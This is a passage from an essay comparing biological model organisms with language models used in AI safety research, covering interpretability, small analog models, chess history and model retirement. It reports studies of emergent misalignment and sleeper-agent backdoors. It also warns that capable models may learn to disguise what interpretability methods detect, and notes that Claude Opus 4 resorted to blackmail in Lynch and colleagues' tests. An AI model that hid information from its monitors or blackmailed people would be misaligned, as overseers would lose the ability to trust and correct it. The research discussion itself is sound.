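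A method can fail on a new architecture even if the mechanism is still there. To find out what a component does, researchers often replace its activity and watch how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that in a mixture-of-experts model, the replacement can also change which experts the router picks in later layers. This makes it hard to separate the component's own effect from the effect of using different experts.

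### Misbehaviour under a new training method

The general claim of emergent misalignment, that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, is one safety finding that survived a change of training pipeline. Researchers first saw this effect after fine-tuning on chosen examples, and later after reinforcement learning, which has become a larger part of post-training.

Betley's recipe, training on insecure code, worked much less well in the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. Those models differ from the GPT-4o that Betley used in size, data, architecture and post-training, so nobody can tell which difference was responsible. A developer who remembered the general claim would have known what to look for in a new model, but one who tested only with insecure code could easily have found nothing.

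Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also gives researchers more to explain. A model trained this way may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and an account of how attention heads determine the next token covers only one small step of that process. They also want to know whether the written reasoning matches the computation that produces the answer. They can't learn much about that from GPT-2, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers.

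### A target that doesn't exist yet and may react

Safety researchers often want to know about a model that nobody has built, so they can't use Steel's method, which compares late stages in both systems.

Developers can also change the next model because of what researchers found in the last one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that improved safety training, some of it based on interpretability research, may have made it harder to plant hidden behaviour like that of the sleeper agents. If so, the 2024 result applies less to newer models partly because people took the problem seriously. This is good for safety, but the findings that worry developers most may therefore go out of date fastest.

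More worryingly, developers may remove the evidence of a problem but leave the problem itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if developers use interpretability methods to police their models, capable models may learn to disguise or spread out the information these methods detect. Biology's closest parallel is antibiotic resistance, where bacteria evolve in response to the drugs people use against them, but human biology doesn't change in response to published research on fruit flies.

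### Which models does a model represent?

Ankeny and Leonelli's questions about scope and target are hard to answer for a neural network. Networks used as stand-ins for animals and people share no ancestry with them, and another problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that researchers only partly understand how the networks work. Hardalupas suggests treating them as Krogh organisms, which lowers expectations because such organisms usually don't support broad generalisations. The suggestion works rather well for a tiny transformer that does modular addition.

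Using one language model to stand in for another is difficult because each model belongs to many classes. Most of Nemotron-H's token-mixing layers are like those of recurrent networks, but the few layers that do most of its lookups are like those of transformers. It shares the task of predicting text with nearly all language models, and its post-training perhaps only with other Nvidia models. The right class depends on what causes the behaviour in question.

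The encyclopedia describes a proposal by Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda that an organism carries models, each made from selected parts of it, rather than being a model itself. On this view, GPT-2 as a whole needn't represent anything in particular for its induction heads to represent a mechanism found in many networks. Its tendency to ramble represents little beyond language models of its era.

### What AI researchers can do that biologists can't

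AI researchers can rerun training with one step changed, which nobody can do with the evolution of the mouse. Betley and colleagues did this when they presented their insecure code as course material. Comparisons between existing models are harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues, for example, attribute their results to the conversion as a whole, because it changed both the training objective and the data. Most researchers cannot afford to rerun the pretraining of a frontier model, but they can repeat post-training, which does much to shape behaviour, on a smaller model.

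Researchers with a model's weights can also record everything that happens inside it. Worm biologists never had such complete access, since their map left out the strength of each connection. Even complete access doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes small networks that learned a type of abstract algebra. Researchers published an explanation of them in 2023, others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third group found in 2025 that both were incomplete. The computation required is another obstacle, because one detailed method can take thousands of hours of chip time on a model with only 9 billion parameters.

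The biggest advantage is that researchers can repeat an old experiment on each new model. Scientists could not ethically give people aflatoxin to see whether they responded like rats, but AI researchers can often run the equivalent test within days of a model's release. They then don't need to guess from the old model whether the new one shows a behaviour they can test directly. The old model is still useful for deciding what to test and how.

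A negative retest is only as good as the method. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a probability p that a new model has some mechanism, and the test would detect it with probability s if it were there. If the test never gives false alarms, the probability after a negative result is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose the probability p that the new model has the habit is 80%. If the test detects 90% of cases, a negative result lowers that probability to about 29%. If the new architecture has reduced the detection rate s to 30%, a negative result lowers it only to about 74%. Researchers can estimate s by training a known habit into the new model and checking whether the test finds it, but Szablewski and colleagues showed that the estimate may depend on the training method.

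Automation could further reduce the effort of retesting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes AI agents that choose and run interpretability tools themselves. But so far, agents with tools that examine a model's internal activity have not clearly outperformed agents that study only its behaviour.

### Small analogs of frontier models

Outside researchers can't run many of these tests on frontier models, because most developers of the best models keep the weights private. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months, with weights that anyone could download. The analog would have a similar architecture, the same training data and 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The developer would finish its training by distillation, which means training it on the frontier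 model's answers.

The best argument for the proposal is that analogs would keep up with changes in design. If a company switched to a hybrid architecture, outsiders would have a small hybrid to study within a few months, instead of extrapolating from an old transformer.

The evidence that findings would transfer from the analog is weaker than Upadhyay and colleagues suggest when they call such transfer reliable. In one experiment they cite, researchers found a way to steer a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters away from a planted behaviour, then adapted it to a larger Qwen model and to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, where the behaviour went from almost certain to under 5%. In another, researchers transferred steering from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one in these experiments,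 whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The researchers also needed access to the larger model's internals to adapt the steering, so only the developer could do this with a private model.

Szablewski and colleagues found that interpretability methods detected quirks less often when models had acquired them through distillation. Two networks can also give the same answers through different computations. Failing to find a deceptive mechanism in the analog would therefore be poor evidence that the frontier model had none. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may appear only in the larger model.

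Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. That is probably too low if the analog has to train on the same data as the frontier model. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so an analog with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters should cost about 0.5% to 5% as much. They mention this relationship but expect savings from shared infrastructure, which wouldn't reduce the amount of computation. For a frontier model that cost $100 million to train, the analog would cost $500,000 to $5 million, which the developer could still afford.

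Even so, analogs would be worth having, mainly for discovering problems and developing tools. A failure in the analog would give the developer something specific to check in the frontier model, but finding no failure should not reassure anyone about the frontier model. The law would be considerably more useful if it also required developers to repeat the main outside findings on the frontier model and publish how many held. After a few generations of models, researchers would know how often findings from small models hold in large ones, much as Kachroo and colleagues measured how often human genes work in yeast.

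## What a field gains and loses by keeping one standard system

A biologist who starts working on fruit flies today can order mutant strains by post, look up what other laboratories have learned about a gene, and compare new results with a century of earlier ones. None of this depends on how closely a fly resembles a person. Earlier researchers built these resources, so the fly has become more useful even though its biology has hardly changed.

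In *Repertoires*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2016) call such an arrangement a repertoire, which includes the skills, materials, institutions and habits that keep a research community going after its first project ends. According to *Repertoires as Blueprints*, *C. elegans* researchers had standard strains, shared methods, large collections of data, databases, stock centres, long-term funding for basic research, and a custom of sharing data before publication.

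A stock centre keeps living strains and sends them to other laboratories. The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center (2018), in Indiana, reported that it shipped 4,500 stocks a week and had supplied 2,018 laboratories in 66 countries in 2017. The most popular stock that year makes the yeast protein GAL4 in the fly's neurons. Gehring's group used the same protein to grow extra eyes on flies. A laboratory that orders the stock can switch on a gene of its choice in those neurons without first building the GAL4 strain.

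Maintaining a standard system takes constant work. The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center had 52 stockkeepers and used 294,000 vials of fly food a month. Money can also run out. In August 2025 the center relayed an appeal for donations to save FlyBase, the main database of fly genetics.

Many biologists study axolotls and planarian flatworms, but Ankeny and Leonelli don't count them as model organisms because they lack parts of the repertoire that the most successful species have. If the repertoire matters this much, an organism's record of discoveries partly reflects how much people have invested in it. A long list of discoveries in flies is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that flies are typical animals.

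### What standardisation costs

Results are easier to compare when the animals are alike. Biologists inbreed laboratory strains until the animals are genetically almost identical, and they standardise cages, food and procedures. If two groups of mice then differ, the experimental treatment is probably the cause.

Patients vary much more than inbred mice do. Suppose a treatment works in 30% of genetic backgrounds, and ten laboratories test it on the same inbred strain. All ten will probably get the same result, but their agreement doesn't show whether the treatment works in other backgrounds. Mouse strain mattered in this way in the experiments on SIRT6 and lifespan.

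Researchers sometimes reintroduce variety once they understand the standard animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes efforts to expose laboratory mice to microbes again, because very clean mice can be poor models of human patients. Making an animal's behaviour more natural is harder, because a richer environment needs new equipment and new standards, which also limit what the animal can do.

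A standard organism can also crowd out research on others. Ankeny and Leonelli mention critics who think the idea of model organisms is "swamping out" other biology and complain that researchers feel they must present whatever species they study as a model organism. Bolker's worry that convenient animals give a biased picture of development becomes more serious if funding and journals also favour those animals.

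### Chess as the Drosophila of AI

AI researchers had a standard system long before language models. When the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time to play chess in 1965, he called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) shows that chess players had already built much of what a research community needs, including a notation that was easy to convert for computers, a large library of recorded games, numerical ratings and regular tournaments. A programmer could therefore measure every improvement, which was much harder for someone working on translation or reasoning.

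In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to choose a chess move. It could examine every possible move to a fixed depth, or it could examine only a few promising moves, as people do. Shannon preferred the selective approach but worked out the exhaustive one in detail, using a procedure called minimax.

Minimax assumes that each player will make the best available move. Suppose White is considering two moves, and positive scores favour White. Black's replies to the first move lead to scores of +3 or −5, and replies to the second lead to +1 or 0. Black would choose −5 after the first move and 0 after the second, so White should play the second, even though the first could lead to +3. A refinement called alpha–beta pruning reduces the number of positions the program must check. If it has already found that the second move guarantees at least 0, it can reject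 the first as soon as it finds the reply worth −5, without checking Black's other replies.

No computer can search a whole game by examining every possible position, because there are too many. Each position has about 38 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 38^4 positions, or about 2 million. Each further move multiplies the work by 38. A typical master game has 84 moves in all, which gives about 10^133 possibilities.

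Minimax still had practical advantages. It was easy to program, and one version fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. It also played better on faster computers. After a minimax program won the first computer chess championships of the Association for Computing Machinery in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned selective search. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

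John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was unimpressed. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He named three methods that human players use and that tournament programs did without:

1. **Ignoring unpromising moves.** Some early programs did this but occasionally threw out good moves. Around 1969 programmers found that examining every move won more games.
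2. **Learning from similar positions.** An early Soviet program rejected a move if a similar one had already failed, unless something relevant had changed. Later programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times.
3. **Dividing the board.** People often analyse the two sides of the board separately and then consider how they affect each other. Programs always treated the position as a whole.

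McCarthy wanted computer chess tournaments to limit computing power severely, for example to one second per move on a standard machine, so that programmers would need better ideas to win. He also blamed funders. In the 1970s he told a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's chess program could help computers recognise complex patterns. The manager accepted this but asked the student not to acknowledge the agency's support in his dissertation.

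### Which chess methods proved useful later

Ensmenger concluded too early, in 2011, that computer chess had produced few fundamental insights and, unlike the fly, had never had a "second act". In 2017 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. It used a neural network to judge positions and choose which moves to examine, and searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, showing that the selective search programmers had dropped around 1970 was very powerful once a network could learn what to select. In an editorial about AlphaZero, Kasparov called chess "a Drosophila of reasoning" and argued that it still had a role as a laboratory for studying thought.

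However, the new method came from research on Go. A Go position can have up to 361 possible moves, too many for exhaustive search, so programmers had to find another approach. McCarthy correctly predicted that Go programs would have to ignore most moves. He also thought they would have to divide the board into parts, but DeepMind's programs became superhuman without any explicit step for doing so.

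Exhaustive search had little use outside games of this kind, but the chess rating system spread widely. Arpad Elo designed it so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If A and B are the ratings, the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, has used Elo ratings to rank language models. A 100-point Elo lead gives an expected score of about 64%.

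Chess researchers turned to exhaustive search because tournaments rewarded winning and minimax won, though AlphaZero later showed that chess didn't require it. Safety researchers could make the same mistake if they judged methods mainly by how well they detect planted habits in one standard set of trait models. Szablewski and colleagues found that a method that works well on habits planted in one way can work badly on habits planted in another.

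### Can researchers keep an old model as they keep a strain?

Some AI models are easier to preserve than any animal and others are much harder, depending mainly on whether the developer lets people download the weights.

| | Fly strain | Model with downloadable weights | Model available only through a company's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers get it | A stock centre posts it | They download a copy | They send requests to the company's computers |
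| Whether it changes | Slowly, through mutation | The weights stay the same | The company can change it without notice |
| What researchers can examine | Most of it, with effort | Everything inside the network | Usually only its answers |
| What ends access | Nobody feeds the flies | Every copy is lost | The company withdraws it |

Researchers who study downloadable models such as Pythia and GPT-2 already have some of the shared resources that biologists have for standard organisms. They use the same weights and software tools, so they can compare their results directly. Websites that host models do much of what a stock centre does for living strains, at far lower cost, because files can be copied exactly and don't have to be kept alive. To repeat an experiment, researchers also need the original prompts, settings and software, which the weights don't include.

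Researchers who use a company's service may not know which model answered. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) notes that Anthropic could pass requests that triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone studying how Fable 5 responds to dangerous requests could therefore end up studying Opus 4.8.

Companies also withdraw models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this affects medical research. The team used a language model to read about 61,000 abstracts published since 2022 and record which models the researchers had used. Two people checked the results for 50 abstracts and found them 96.2% accurate on average. The team also looked up when developers had retired, or planned to retire, the 50 most common models.

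There were 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers. Commercial models with private weights made up 77.7% of the mentions, and models with downloadable weights made up 12.2%. In 41.6% of cases, the developer had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years afterwards. In 2.9%, the model was already gone when the paper was published. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 after 16 months, and 57 of the 172 papers that mentioned it came out too late for readers to repeat the work on the same service.

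OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 for retirement on 11 December 2026, also 16 months after its release, and at least 170 of the papers used it. The share at risk may be higher than 41.6%, because Wolfrath and colleagues counted a model as safe if its developer had not announced a retirement date. These models included GPT-4o, which accounted for about 1,300 papers. The study covers medicine, so it doesn't measure how often alignment research has the same problem. The researchers used GPT-4o to read the abstracts, so their own method also depends on a commercial model.

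One recommendation is that researchers use downloadable models for work that others will need to repeat, and store the weights with the paper. This suits much interpretability research, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular company's best product deceives its users.

### Promises to preserve retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and gave the value of research on past models as one reason. A retired model could therefore become available again, which would be impossible if the company had deleted the weights. But keeping the weights doesn't give outsiders access to them, just as a stock centre that froze every strain but sent none out would be of little use to biologists.

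xAI, the developer of Grok, went further with one old model. In August 2025 it published the weights of Grok 2.5, which newer versions had already replaced. Anyone can now keep a copy, but anyone can also train away its safeguards, and xAI can't take it back. A company worried about misuse could instead run retired models for approved researchers. That would cost something in chips and staff, though much less than training a new model.

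Researchers may also want weaker models in future because they use less computing power. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* predicts that AI systems will take over much of the labour of safety research. Computing power would then limit how many experiments they could run, so it would be worth a good deal of effort to make each experiment smaller.

Suppose an experiment requires running a large model a million times, and an AI researcher of the same size uses 1,000 runs to set it up. The total is about a million runs. If the AI researcher spends ten times as much effort redesigning the experiment for a model that is 100 times cheaper, the cost falls to

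10,000 + 1,000,000/100 = 20,000

which is about a fiftieth of the original. The essay admits that the smaller experiment would often be less informative. It also expects these future models to be new ones, about as capable as today's but cheaper to run. The argument therefore supports developing methods and tests on models at today's level more than it supports keeping today's weights.

### How far published research is behind

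Even a model that is still available may be well behind the frontier when a study appears. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched an index of academic work for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks, such as medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best one available at the time of the test, using a scale of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150.

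The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. In papers from early 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

The gap was positive under every assumption about when the tests were run, but its size is much less certain. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor mostly assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. It was 3.52 in the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, but those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers gave dates far more often than researchers who tested coding.

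The audit found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, so it gives little reason to think that studies with old models mostly make AI look worse than it is. A greater concern is how broadly researchers state their conclusions. In an estimated 52.5% of abstracts, they presented their findings as being about AI in general, not about the models they tested.

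*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that used it. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. Randomised trials, the strongest kind of study, were among the furthest behind. Of the trials that named a model, 62% tested a family whose developer had stopped updating it.

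Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, because trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies. But there were only 22 such trials, and the comparison doesn't separate bad choices from slow trials. A two-year trial that started with GPT-3.5 in 2023 would count as a study of a discontinued family, even if GPT-3.5 had been a sensible choice at the start.

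### How different claims age

A study of an old model can still be current. Iacono examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026, chosen for variety rather than at random. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. In 35 of the studies, at least one model already had a successor. Only three studies clearly repeated some of their tests on a newer model. One person chose and coded the studies in two days with help from GPT-5.6, so the figures are illustrative, not estimates for the whole field.

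The more useful part of the paper is its argument that age affects some claims much more than others. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had solved 33.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix real faults in software. That measurement will remain true however good later models become, provided readers know which version OpenAI tested and with what tools.

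The claim that language models can fix only about a third of such faults is about present ability. The original measurement was sound, but the claim was out of date by August 2025, when GPT-5 solved 74.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 80.8% by April 2026. Different prompts and tools may explain part of the rise.

A claim about mechanism can last longer, but a new score may not be enough to test it. Suppose researchers had found that half of GPT-4o's failures happened because it lost track of changes across several files. GPT-4o failed on 66.8% of the problems, so this cause would account for 33.4% of all problems. GPT-5 failed on only 25.1%, so the cause must have become less common, but it could still explain all of GPT-5's failures or none of them. To find out, someone would have to look at how GPT-5 fails. Iacono recommends repeating a small, carefully chosen set of cases on the new model,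 which takes much less work than repeating the whole study.

Alignment findings often combine claims about past behaviour, present behaviour and mechanism. Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in the tests by Lynch and colleagues, which is a measurement of one model at one time. Whether Anthropic's current models would do the same is a separate question, and the answer can change quickly because a developer can alter behaviour through post-training or the instructions it gives the model. An explanation of why Opus 4 did it is a claim about mechanism, and might apply to later models too.

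Testing such an explanation may require going back to the original model. Researchers twice found gaps in the 2023 account of how small networks learn abstract algebra, which was possible because anyone can train such a network and look inside it. If a retired model's weights are private, only its developer can look inside it.
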